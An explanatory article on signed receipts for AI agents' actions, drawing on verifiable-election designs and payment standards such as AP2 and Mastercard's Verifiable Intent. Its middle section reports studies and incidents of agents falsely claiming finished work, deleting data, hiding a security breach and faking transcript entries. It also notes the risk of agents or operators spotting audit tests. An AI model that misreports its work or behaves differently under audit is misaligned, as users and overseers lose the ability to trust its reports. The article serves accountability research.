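# Verifiable receipts for what an AI agent did on a user's behalf

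## What is a receipt for an agent's action, and why is it needed?

AI agents are programs that use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A person can ask one to buy a train ticket, reply to an email or file a form, and the agent will use whatever websites it needs to do it. Afterwards, the person mostly learns what happened from the agent's own summary or from a log that the company running the agent keeps. A receipt, by contrast, is a signed record of a single action that the user can check without trusting whoever provides it.

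In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example of the trouble that arises without a receipt. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The user disputes the charge, and three companies look up their records. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge.

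All three records may be accurate and still not settle the dispute, because nothing in them links the charge to the task. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier. Since then, the agent has been able to present an access token, a piece of data that represents the user's permission, and that token allowed checkout. The instruction not to buy applied only to this task and was never sent outside the agent provider's systems, so the retailer could not distinguish this order from one the user had asked for. The records are also hard to match, because the retailer may recognise the agent provider without knowing which agent placed the order, and the payment service may list the same customer under another label. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) covers a banking conference where panelists discussed a similar problem for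 banks, which may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

The agent provider, whose product went wrong, holds the only record that supports the user. If the provider loses that record or produces a different version of it, the user has little other evidence.

Cases like this involve four parties. The *user* is the person the agent acts for (some papers write "owner" or "principal"). The *agent* is the software that takes the actions. The *operator* is the company or person that runs that software, here the agent provider. A *service* is any outside party the agent deals with, here the retailer and the payment service, and elsewhere perhaps a bank, a mail provider or a public office. Companies tend to sell the agent and its operation as one product, but the agent and the operator can fail separately. An agent can misreport its work even when its operator is honest,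 and an operator can edit the log of an agent that reported accurately. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer is both user and operator, and has only the agent to worry about.

### Hashes, signatures and encryption

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and a small change in the data gives a different one. A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one secret and one public. The signer combines a record's fingerprint with the secret key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record.

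A toy example can be worked by hand. Suppose a shop wants to sign the record SHIRT 29, for a shirt sold at $29. It first computes a fingerprint by numbering the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, adding them to the two digits, and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. The letters total 74 and the digits 11, which makes 85, so the fingerprint is 19. The shop then raises 19 to the power of its secret key, 7, and divides by 33. The remainder, 13, is the signature. The public key is 3, together with the number 33. To check the record, the user raises 13 to the 3rd power, which gives 2,197, and divides by 33. The remainder is 19, which matches the fingerprint, so the record passes. If someone changes the record to SHIRT 39, its fingerprint becomes 20, which no longer matches the 19 from the signature, so the check fails.

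This scheme is too weak for real use. SHIRT 92 has the same fingerprint as SHIRT 29, so a forger could swap the digits unnoticed, and anyone who factors 33 into 3 times 11 can work out the secret key. SHA-256, a real hash function, has 2 to the power 256 possible fingerprints, and no one knows a practical way to find two records that share one. Real signature schemes use numbers so large that ordinary computers can't work out the secret key.

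A valid signature proves only that a holder of the secret key signed exactly this data. The data can still be false, and it also matters which data the signature covers. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a receipt for every tool call, which is a request a model makes to outside software, such as an email search. The software that executes the request records the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output, then computes a code over those fields with a key that the model cannot access. If anyone alters the tool's name, the code no longer matches. The receipt also holds a count of results, such as three emails. Basu lists this count among the protected fields, but the printed formula leaves it out, so someone could change the 3 to a 5 and the code would still match. Only a checker who had the raw output could catch the change. Basu's codes also use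 the same secret key for making and checking. That suits a company that wants to catch its own model's errors, but not a user who distrusts the company, because anyone who can check a code can also forge one.

Public-key encryption uses a key pair in the opposite way to signing. Anyone can encrypt a message with the user's public key, but only the user's secret key can decrypt it. Receipts need encryption because they may describe purchases, messages or medical matters. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service encrypts the receipt's contents with the user's public key and then signs the result with its own key. A public log can then store the receipt without its operators being able to read it. The contents are only an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and whether the request succeeded,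 failed or was refused.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Users need receipts because they cannot rely on self-reports, whether the agent's summary or the operator's log. The best evidence for this is that models often misstate what they did.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, on reviewing sets of files such as the code of a billing service or a batch of mathematical proofs. Each set was small enough for the model to take in whole. The researchers recorded every run and counted a file as read if the agent had received even one line unique to it. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a full review, in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted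 the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32%.

Those rates come from tasks that the team deliberately made demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. The tasks also involved reading files, so the rates don't estimate how likely an agent is to misreport an order.

Customer service is nearer to what an ordinary user would hand over. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated conversations in which agents changed flights, handled returns or sorted out phone problems, while a database kept track of what had really happened. The agents failed 1,730 times. In the airline and retail failures they claimed success 45–48% of the time. One agent, for instance, announced a $686 refund of which the database had no trace. As a share of all the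 conversations, successes and failures together, false claims of success come to about 6%, which is probably the better figure to keep in mind. (The agents in these tasks work for the company and not for the customer, though it is hard to see why that would make the same models more truthful elsewhere.)

By contrast, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures on the phone tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently. An independent check may discourage false claims, but Advani is cautious about this conclusion because it rests on one domain and 15 cases, and the phone tasks may differ in other ways. Asking a second model to judge the transcript helped very little. Advani tried five models with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges seem to have treated a confident closing message as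 a sign that the work was done.

Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes the best-known incident outside the laboratory. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted the database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, and then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known the options, but the difference would have mattered little to a user who believed the answer.

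It is not known how common such incidents are among users in general. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) found 6,623 Reddit complaints about agents' conduct, of which 679 described an agent misreporting its own actions, but people post about what annoys them, and the paper does not treat the count as a rate. Its survey of 73 experienced users is more informative. The failures they rated most serious were mostly the ones they expected to be hardest to notice, including misreported actions. One participant had started reviewing code changes before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary. Programmers can do this because their tools keep a separate history of every file, but someone whose agent has booked a hotel or written to a landlord has no comparable record to check.

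Outsiders can make matters worse. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts and file storage and let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break the agents. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and sometimes reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents with a planted file that could load in place of a code library their program needed. The planted code ran in 62 trials. The agents had shown some awareness of the risk in 46 of these, but only 13 of the final reports mentioned a security problem, and some reports denied that the code had run. In one trial the agent deleted the file that the code had left as a marker. The researchers could still establish what had happened because they had file-system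 logs that did not depend on the agent.

Figuera argues that if an attacker or a bug has taken over the code that acts, it has also taken over the code that writes the log. Full transcripts are better evidence than summaries, but they can also be falsified. Smyth and colleagues mention an incident in which agents faked transcript entries.

That leaves the operator, who can rewrite the log before the user sees it. This concern is based more on operators' motive and opportunity than on measurements of how often they do it. In the shirt case, a provider that might have to refund the purchase holds the only copy of the sentence that would oblige it to do so. Most providers would presumably hand it over, but the user cannot tell whether theirs did.

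### Four questions that a record might answer

"What did my agent do?" runs together several questions, and they need different kinds of evidence:

1. What did the user allow?
2. What did the agent do?
3. Is the record complete?
4. Was the result what the user wanted?

Signatures can help establish what the user permitted if someone signs the user's limits before the agent starts work, creating what designers call a mandate. They can also help establish what the agent did if a party other than the agent or its operator signs, most obviously the service that received the request. With both signatures, the shirt dispute might never have begun. In Fortune, Luitel imagines the notice the user would get instead: the agent searched three stores and tried to check out, but the purchase did not go through because the user had not authorised buying.

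Completeness is easier to overlook. A user could hold valid receipts for three searches but none for the purchase, and checking those receipts would not reveal the purchase. Figuera therefore treats the validity of each receipt and the completeness of the set as separate properties. Signatures still help if they cover a numbered sequence or a whole list, because a missing entry then leaves a visible gap.

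No signature can prove that the user got what they wanted. Even if the user had allowed the purchase, and the agent bought a $29 shirt in the right size from an honest shop with every receipt in order, it could still be a shirt the user would never wear. Basu makes a related point about much heavier cryptography, which can prove that a model ran exactly as specified even though its answer may be wrong. Part of the problem is that somebody has to turn a loose request into limits that a shop's computer can apply. Luitel proposes that the user approve the translated version and the provider keep the original sentence, so that investigators can compare the two. That comparison requires judgement, and two reasonable people might disagree about whether "a shirt" included a polo shirt.

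## What does a verifiable election let a voter check?

Like people who use agents, voters give an instruction to a machine that someone else runs, and they can't see how the machine handles it. Officials later announce a result. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have designed elections in which voters can check what happened to their votes. An election is *end-to-end verifiable* if these checks cover a vote's whole path, from the voter's choice to the final count. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014) requires that the checks work even for a voter who trusts none of the software, hardware, officials or observers.

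*An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016) divides verification into three checks. A vote is *cast as intended* if the ballot contains the choice the voter made, *recorded as cast* if that ballot reaches the official list unchanged, and *counted as recorded* if the announced result follows from the list. Anyone can test the equipment with trial ballots, but only the voter can confirm that their own ballot is right, because nobody else knows what they meant to choose. The voter, or a friend with a copy of the voter's take-home receipt, can check the recording by comparing the receipt with the official list. Anyone with a computer can check the count.

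All three checks could succeed even if officials had added ballots for people who didn't vote. In *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) therefore also want the list of people who voted to be checkable.

These checks would not need cryptography if votes were public. Keeler and Smyth point out in *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) that voters could put their names on their ballots, but this would end secrecy. The difficulty is letting voters recognise their own vote on a public list without revealing to anyone else how they voted.

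### Scantegrity II: codes in invisible ink

In *Scantegrity II* (Chaum, Carback and colleagues, 2009), voters fill in an oval beside a candidate's name and a scanner reads the marks, as with many paper ballots. Each oval also contains a random code, in ink that stays invisible until the voter marks it with a special pen. A voter who fills in their candidate's oval might see the code 417. They write it and the ballot's number on a slip and take the slip home.

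After the polls close, the election website shows the codes of the marked ovals for each ballot number, without the candidates' names. If the voter finds 417 under their ballot number, the officials have recorded a mark in the right oval. The slip does not reveal the vote, because the codes differ from ballot to ballot and 417 could belong to any candidate.

A corrupt printer could still steal votes by putting one candidate's code beside another's name. To prevent this, the officials publish a *commitment* to every code and its candidate before the election. Like a hash, a commitment conceals the data, but it would no longer match if the officials later changed a code. On election day, voters may take a ballot from the pile and fill in every oval to reveal all its codes. The website later shows which candidate each of those codes belongs to, and the voter compares this with the paper. Nobody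 may cast a ballot after testing it.

Takoma Park, Maryland, held the first public election using Scantegrity II in November 2009, when 1,722 voters chose a mayor and city council. Carback, Chaum and colleagues adapted the counting software from an older system called Punchscan (*Scantegrity II Municipal Election at Takoma Park*). The software links codes to candidates through an intermediate table, so every link has two halves, and officials keep both encrypted. After the count, they must open one randomly chosen half of each link, which can expose a false link without connecting a voter's code to a candidate. By Ali and Murray's account, an official who tampers with one vote has a 50% chance of getting caught, so the chance of changing ten votes unnoticed is about 1 in 1,000. The outside auditors at Takoma Park all concluded that the outcome was correct.

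The invisible ink also helps settle disputes. In an earlier version of Scantegrity, the codes were visible from the start, so a voter could falsely complain that the website showed the wrong one, and officials had to find the paper ballot to refute the complaint. With invisible ink, a voter who marks one oval sees only one code. Takoma Park used three-digit codes, so in a race with three candidates, a liar would have about a 1 in 500 chance of guessing another valid code on the same ballot. If a voter knows a valid code that the website doesn't show, something has probably gone wrong with the election.

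### Helios and the Benaloh challenge

Helios is a voting system for clubs, student governments and similar groups, which runs in a web browser. The browser encrypts the vote, so the voter sees a string of meaningless characters and has no direct way to know whether it contains their choice. Helios deals with this through the *Benaloh challenge*, named after the cryptographer Josh Benaloh. The voter may demand that the device open an encrypted ballot and show what is inside, but must then cast a different one. Adida, in *Helios*, sets out the steps:

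1. The voter fills in a ballot without logging in.
2. The voting program encrypts the choices and displays a hash of the result.
3. The voter decides whether to audit the ballot or seal it.
4. If the voter audits it, the program reveals the random number that it used in the encryption. The voter can repeat the encryption with separate software and compare the hashes. The program then encrypts the choices again with a new random number, and the voter returns to step 3.
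5. If the voter seals it, the program deletes the random number and the readable choices, and asks the voter to log in and cast the ballot.
6. Helios posts the voter's name and encrypted ballot on a public list, where the voter can find it.

A small example from Keeler and Smyth helps show why step 4 is convincing. The public values are 23, 5 and 8. To encrypt a vote for candidate 2 with the random number 3, the program raises 5 to the power 3 and divides by 23, which leaves a remainder of 10. It then multiplies 5 to the power 2 by 8 to the power 3 and divides by 23, which leaves a remainder of 12. The encrypted ballot is the pair (10, 12). When the voter challenges it, the program reveals the 3, and anyone can redo the calculation to check the pair.

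If the program had secretly encrypted a vote for candidate 1, the pair would be (10, 7). The program could not pass this off as a vote for candidate 2 by revealing a different random number, because 3 is the only number from 0 to 21 that makes the first half 10, and with 3, a vote for candidate 2 makes the second half 12. Once the voter has the pair or its hash, the program can reveal only one combination of candidate and random number that matches it.

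The challenge works because the program has to produce the encrypted ballot before the voter decides whether to challenge or seal it. A program that alters votes therefore can't restrict its changes to ballots that will be sealed. If voters challenge 1% of ballots at random, a device that alters 300 ballots has about a 5% chance of avoiding detection by a challenge.

Those odds depend on the device being unable to predict who will challenge. Benaloh (2007), in *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing*, warns that a device that could identify the ballots nobody will audit could alter them freely, and even a statistical hint would be enough to put the result in doubt. Benaloh's polling-place design therefore keeps voters' identities from the device. Poll workers check who someone is, and the device receives only a card with the type of ballot. Helios asks for a login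 last for the same reason. Benlog's *Responding to Ronald* (2007) adds that representatives of parties and civil liberties groups could use the machines alongside voters all day, since preparing a ballot does not require identifying the person at the machine. The protection is weaker on the web. Adida concedes that a corrupt Helios server could ask for the login first, which voters might not notice, or recognise people by their network addresses.

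To count the votes, Helios shuffles the encrypted ballots to separate them from the names, decrypts them, and publishes a proof that it did both correctly. To prove the shuffle, the server makes 80 more shuffles of the same ballots. For each one, a hash determines whether the server must reveal the extra shuffle or the difference between it and the real one. Revealing only one of these keeps the real shuffle secret. A server that had replaced a vote could correctly reveal at most one of the two, so its chance of passing all 80 checks would be 1 in 2^80.

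### Prêt à Voter and its use in Victoria

Prêt à Voter conceals the vote by shuffling the candidates' names. Each paper ballot lists the names on the left, in its own random order, and has boxes on the right. The voter marks a box, tears the ballot in two, shreds the names and keeps a copy of the boxes as a receipt. Someone who sees a mark in the third box can't tell whose name was beside it. The right half also carries an encrypted copy of the order of names, which the election's trustees can decrypt together during the count.

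*vVote* (Culnane, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) adapted this design for the November 2014 state election in Victoria, Australia, where it took 1,121 votes at polling places in the state and overseas. Victorians rank candidates in order of preference, and one of their two ballots had about 30. Ranking that many names listed in random order seemed too hard to do by hand, so voters used a touch screen, which printed their rankings on a separate sheet in the same order as the names on their ballot. The voter could lay the two sheets side by side, check that the numbers matched the right names, and then shred the list of names. The remaining sheet was the receipt, and the voter could later look for its serial number and column of numbers on a public website.

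The team decided against Benaloh challenges, partly because voters would have had to fill in the 30 preferences again after each one. Voters could instead challenge a ballot before using it. The system then had to prove that the printed order of names matched the encrypted one, and the voter took a fresh ballot. Because a blank ballot contains nothing private, a helper could assist and other people could watch. Checking the ballot while it was still blank also avoided arguments about what the voter had entered.

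The servers that accepted the votes digitally signed the receipts. A voter whose vote was missing from the website could use a receipt with a valid signature to prove that the officials' system had failed. A complaint without a valid signature would be weak evidence, which protected the officials against false accusations. But the signature could not help a voter whose touch screen had printed the wrong preferences. As Culnane and colleagues acknowledge, only the voter knows what they entered, so their word is the only evidence for such a complaint.

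The checks were hard to use in practice. Voters had to download an app to check the signature, and testing a blank ballot interrupted them just as they were about to vote. Many districts had too few electronic votes to publish, so nobody could verify them. The proof also didn't cover the election result, because officials added the electronic votes to a much larger paper count that had no such proof.

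### Why voters cannot prove how they voted

A voting system is *receipt-free* if voters cannot prove to others how they voted, even if they want to. The name is a little confusing, since Scantegrity II and Prêt à Voter both give voters a receipt to take home. The receipt shows that the list includes their vote but not what the vote was.

Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra introduced the idea of a verifiable election that gives voters no proof of how they voted in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections* (1994). Earlier verifiable designs had let voters leave with such proof, which made it practical to buy or extort votes. In an ordinary polling booth, a voter can take a bribe and still vote as they please, because the buyer cannot check how they voted.

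Encryption alone does not solve the problem, because the voter may be willing to help the buyer or too frightened to refuse. In the example with small numbers, a voter who kept the random number 3 could show it to a buyer along with the posted pair (10, 12), and the buyer could confirm a vote for candidate 2. Helios therefore deletes the random number when the voter seals a ballot, and it does not let voters cast a ballot they have opened, because opening it gives them proof of what it contains.

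Even the choice between opening and casting a ballot can give a coercer some leverage. In Benaloh's example, a coercer tells a voter to choose a certain candidate, then cast the ballot if its encrypted value is odd and open it if the value is even. A disobedient voter prepares a ballot for their own candidate. Half the time the value is odd, and they can cast it safely. Otherwise they need an opened ballot to show the coercer, so they prepare a second one as instructed. If that is also even, they can open it and cast the first. If it is odd, they can't open it without breaking the instructions, and the coercer will find out. The voter gets caught a quarter of the time, which may be enough to frighten most people into obeying. Benaloh's remedy is to print the encrypted value where the voter can't see it until they have chosen whether to cast or open the ballot.

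Helios leaves out this precaution because it doesn't try to be receipt-free. Someone who votes at home may have a coercer looking over their shoulder. Adida made the point with a button labelled "Coerce Me!", which prepares an email containing the random number for the ballot the voter is about to cast.

### Where elections and agents are alike and unlike

Each of the checks in an election has a rough equivalent for agents.

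| Check in an election | Who can make it | Nearest check on an agent | Main difficulty with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast as intended | The voter; auditors with trial ballots | Did the agent's request match the user's instruction? | Instructions are open-ended |
| Recorded as cast | The voter, or anyone with a copy of the receipt | Did the service receive that request? | The service has to supply the evidence |
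| Counted as recorded | Anyone | Did the service carry out the request? | There is no public total to recalculate |
| No added votes | Anyone with the ballots and the list of voters | Did the agent do anything else? | No list covers every service that the agent could have used |

The unwanted shirt from the previous section resembles an added vote, because the shop correctly recorded an order that should not have existed. Election officials can catch an added vote by comparing counts. If 1,722 people signed in and the website lists 1,723 ballots, one ballot is false. A user can't make this comparison because nobody knows in advance how many requests an agent will need to make, or to whom.

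Elections also have the advantage of fixed choices. In Scantegrity II, officials can prepare a code for every possible answer because each ballot has only a few answers. This approach was impractical in Victoria, where a ballot with 30 candidates would have needed a grid of 900 invisible-ink bubbles. An email could contain almost anything, so its receipt has to record what the agent sent.

It matters just as much that an election is public. All the ballots go onto one list, every candidate has a reason to look for errors in it, and a voter who exposes a corrupt machine protects everyone else who used it. An agent's actions are private and scattered across shops, banks and mail providers. Strangers have no right to inspect them and usually no reason to, though a public log of hashes could restore some of the benefit of public checking. If an agent cheats only one user, that user is probably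 the only person who could notice.

Secrecy, on the other hand, is a much smaller problem for agents. Carback and colleagues remark that voters' privacy rules out the kinds of feedback and auditing that are usual in banking. An agent's user is closer to a bank customer. They want to read their receipts, and in a dispute they may want to show them to a bank or a court. A service can therefore write "one shirt, $29" in plain words, sign it, and encrypt it only against outsiders. Most of the ingenuity in Scantegrity II and Prêt à Voter goes into preventing voters from proving something, which is the opposite of what this user needs. (The drawback is that a user who can prove what their agent did may come under pressure to do so.)

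The user may also be better able than a voter to prove what they asked for, because they can keep evidence of it in a signed mandate. A voter cannot keep evidence of the choice they entered without breaking the secrecy of the ballot, so if the machine in Victoria had misprinted a vote, the voter could not have proved it.

### Could a user challenge an agent?

The closest equivalent to a Benaloh challenge would be a test task whose outcome the user already knows. A user could count last month's emails from their landlord and then ask the agent for the number, or ask it to cancel a booking that does not exist and see whether it reports success. They could repeat the shirt request at a shop where they can see their own order history. A consumer group could run thousands of such tasks through ordinary-looking accounts, just as auditors could mix with voters at a polling place.

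Such tests would probably expose an agent that misreports often, but they are less useful for deciding whether to believe an agent about a particular task. An agent that falsely claimed success in 6% of tasks, about the rate in the customer service conversations that Advani analysed, would still pass ten tests in a row more than half the time. A low rate of undetected errors is tolerable in an election because a few altered ballots rarely change who wins, but a user whose agent failed to pay the rent is harmed even if its other tasks went well.

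A test is also harder to disguise from an agent than from a ballot device. A ballot device can work without knowing who is voting, but an agent usually needs the user's accounts, messages and payment details. An auditor's new account, with no past purchases and an empty inbox, might look quite different from a real customer's. Even if the agent isn't scheming, an operator that wanted good audit results could detect likely tests and send them to a more careful model.

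The most serious problem is that many actions cannot be undone. A voter challenges a ballot before casting it, so the challenge has no effect on the election. A test purchase costs money, a test email to a landlord stays in the landlord's inbox, and a false application to a public office could get the user into trouble. Users and auditors would therefore tend to test only harmless tasks, such as searches and counts, and not the actions that users most need to check. An agent or operator could then treat a large payment or a legal filing as almost certainly real. Benaloh warns about the same situation in voting, where the device can identify the ballots that nobody will open.

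Some of these actions allow a better option than a test. An agent can fill a shopping basket, draft an email or complete a form, then stop so that the user can check the draft and, if it is right, let the agent send that same draft. A voter cannot cast a ballot they have opened, because it would prove how they voted. An agent's user has no such restriction and can inspect every important action before it happens. They still need some assurance that the screen showed them the real order and that the shop received the same one.

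## Can a signed confirmation prove what the user allowed?

When an agent shows the user an order and the user's device signs it, the shop can check the signature to confirm that it received the order the device signed. Checking that the user saw that order is harder, because the signature covers data in the device's memory rather than the words the user approved on the screen. Software controls both, so the two can differ. A device should sign exactly what it displayed, a principle security engineers call *what you see is what you sign*.

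Banks faced this problem long before there were agents. EU law requires *dynamic linking* for most online payments, which means the code approving a payment is valid only for the amount and payee shown to the payer. Suppose a customer approves €29 to a shirt shop in a banking app, and malware then changes the payee to a criminal's account. The bank must reject the altered payment because the app computed the code for €29 and the shop. The code doesn't cover the goods, so it would still be valid if the shop sent the wrong shirt.

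*Secure Payment Confirmation*, a specification from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), applies the same idea in a browser. A shop's page requests the payment, and the browser shows the payee, amount and card in a window that the page cannot alter. The user confirms with a fingerprint or PIN, and a key on the device signs those details together with a random number, so that nobody can reuse the signature. The user still has to trust the browser, because the key signs whatever details the browser passes to it.

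### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, using genuine signatures. Bybit's staff wanted to move funds between two of the company's wallets. The main wallet released money only after several people had signed, and each signer kept their secret key on a separate hardware device. The staff prepared the transfer on a web page run by Safe, which supplied the wallet software.

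The attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and changed the page's code. The page displayed the routine transfer but sent the hardware devices a different transaction that would give the attackers control of the wallet. The signers approved this transaction, which their devices showed as technical data they could not readily interpret.

The signatures were valid, but they did not prove what the signers had seen. Having several signers did not help, because they all relied on the same page. Tests by other customers would probably have missed the altered code, because it made the switch only for Bybit's wallet and one other address. A hardware screen that described the transaction in plain words might have prevented the theft. An agent's user similarly needs a screen that the agent cannot control and that shows the order in terms the user understands.

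### Mandates and receipts in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies these ideas to purchases by agents. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent itself as a possible attacker. This is because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message to take over an agent. All checks must therefore run in ordinary code, without a language model.

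Besides the agent and the shop, a purchase involves a *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, which holds the user's card details, and a payment processor, which handles payments for the shop. The user approves the purchase on a *trusted surface*, a screen that must not depend on a language model. If the user is there to approve the order, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent assembles an order with the shop, and the shop signs it.
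2. The agent drafts two mandates. The *Checkout Mandate* contains the shop's signed order and a hash of it. The *Payment Mandate* contains the same hash, the payee, the amount and the card.
3. The trusted surface displays the contents, asks the user to confirm, for instance with a fingerprint, and signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
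5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which checks that the approved order is the one it signed.
6. The payment processor checks the Payment Mandate and signs a *Payment Receipt*. The shop signs a *Checkout Receipt*.

Each receipt contains a result (success or error) and the hash of the mandate it corresponds to. A successful Checkout Receipt also has an order number, and a Payment Receipt has a payment number.

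In a dispute, an investigator can use the hashes to check that the four documents belong to the same purchase. They first recompute the hash of the shop's order and compare it with the hash in both mandates. The hashes won't match if the shop changed the price after the user approved the order. They then hash each mandate and compare the result with the hash in its receipt, which won't match if the receipt came from another purchase. If everything matches, then under AP2 the documents can serve as evidence of what the user and the companies "saw".

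That claim is a little too strong. The documents prove what the trusted surface signed, but the surface may have displayed something else, as the Bybit theft illustrates. In one of AP2's examples, the agent asks a wallet to approve the purchase of a rabbit for $150. Its request contains the text for the confirmation screen and the mandates as separate objects, so the two could disagree. The user's key signs both, so an investigator could later discover a mismatch. To prevent one, the wallet would have to compare them before signing or build the screen from the mandates alone. The documentation makes the trusted surface responsible for displaying the mandates' contents but does not describe such a comparison.

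It also matters whose key signs. AP2 allows either the user's wallet or the operator to hold the signing key. If the wallet holds it, an outside issuer that the shop trusts vouches for the key. If the operator holds it, the operator shows the user the confirmation screen and then signs. The operator must keep this key away from the agent, which protects the user from a faulty agent. But the operator could still sign a mandate that the user never approved, and neither the shop nor the bank would be able to tell, so for a user who distrusts the operator, the mandate is only a better-organised version of the operator's own report. This second arrangement is simpler because it needs no credential set up in advance, and the sample open mandates in the documentation use it.

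The user may also have trouble getting the documents. Both receipts go to the agent, and the credential provider gets a copy of the Payment Receipt. The specification names the agent and the shop as possible sources of the Checkout Mandate and its receipt in a dispute, but does not define how long they must keep these documents or how anyone would request them. An operator could forward everything to the user, but AP2 does not require it.

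### Approving an order and approving limits

Users often want an agent to buy something while they are away. In AP2's example, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The user can't approve the order in advance because it doesn't exist yet. Instead, they approve an *open mandate*, which states limits and includes the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs a *closed mandate* for that order with its own key and presents both mandates. The shop and the payment companies check that the open mandate names this agent and that the order falls within the limits.

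An open Checkout Mandate can limit the shops and the items. An open Payment Mandate can limit the amount, the payees, the cards and the dates, and it can allow repeat purchases up to a total budget. AP2 has no limit for "close to the main stage". Someone could define one, but they would have to supply a procedure for a computer to evaluate it, and a checker must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as unmet. The shop can then ask for the user's direct approval, so users with unusual wishes tend to have to approve the purchase themselves.

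The evidence depends on how the user approved the purchase. If they approved a shirt on the spot, their signature covers that shirt at that price. If they signed an open mandate, their signature covers only the limits they set, and the agent's signature covers the shirt. Anyone with the documents can check whether the order was within those limits, but can't prove from them that the user would have approved that shirt.

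Open mandates are also easier to misuse, because they remain valid while the user is away. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids an agent to use the same open mandate for another order unless the earlier one has been rejected. It suggests that ordinary code check each order before it is signed with the agent's key. Payment companies are allowed but not required to reject overlapping orders, so an attacker who took over the operator's software might buy several shirts with a mandate for one, unless a payment company noticed.

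### Verifiable Intent

In March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what a user authorised, which it developed with Google. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, described it as a record that links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft numbered 0.1, builds this record as a chain of signed credentials:

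- The credential provider, for instance the bank that issued the card, signs a credential with the user's email address, the last four digits of the card and the public key of the user's device. It lasts about a year.
- The user's device signs the second credential. If the user is present, it contains the final order and payment and lasts about 15 minutes. If the agent will buy later, it contains the user's limits and the agent's public key, and lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
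- For a later purchase, the agent signs a third credential in two parts, one with the payment details for the card network and one with the order for the shop. Both parts contain the same hash of the order, and they last about five minutes.

A checker verifies the chain of signatures in order. The bank's signature shows that the device key belongs to the cardholder, the device's signature shows that the cardholder approved these limits for this agent, and the agent's signature ties that approval to one order. If an agent forged the user's approval, the signing key would not match the one in the bank's credential. The short lifetimes limit the damage if someone steals a credential near the end of the chain.

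A confirmation signed on the user's device is stronger evidence for the user than a mandate signed by the operator, because the user's device holds the key and the bank vouches for it. The device could still display one thing and sign another. A FIDO Alliance summary emphasises that the user must confirm with a biometric check such as a fingerprint. That check shows who approved, but the right person can still sign something different from what the screen shows, as Bybit's signers did.

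Some limits in the chain can't be enforced. Mastercard gives the example of a user who wants a racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular tennis shop. Computers can check the amount, the payee and the shop, but the draft treats product names, brands, colours and sizes as background information. The checks would reject an order for $310 but might well accept a child's racket at $290.

Open limits are also hard to reconcile with the EU requirement for dynamic linking, which ties a payment code to one amount and one payee, because a limit of $300 allows a range of amounts. The draft mentions the EU rules for information only and does not claim to comply with them.

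### Standards and live use

AP2 and Verifiable Intent overlap a good deal. Both distinguish between a final order and limits set for a later one, and both use a hash to tie the payment to the order. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, says AP2 standardises how consent is defined and communicated, while Verifiable Intent standardises how it is represented and verified as evidence.

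The FIDO Alliance is the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords with keys stored on a person's devices. It announced on 28 April that it was taking on both projects, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. The FIDO Alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will write the payment specifications. A second group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, works on how users authorise agents more generally. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the two contributions as a foundation to evaluate and develop, so the final standard may differ from both.

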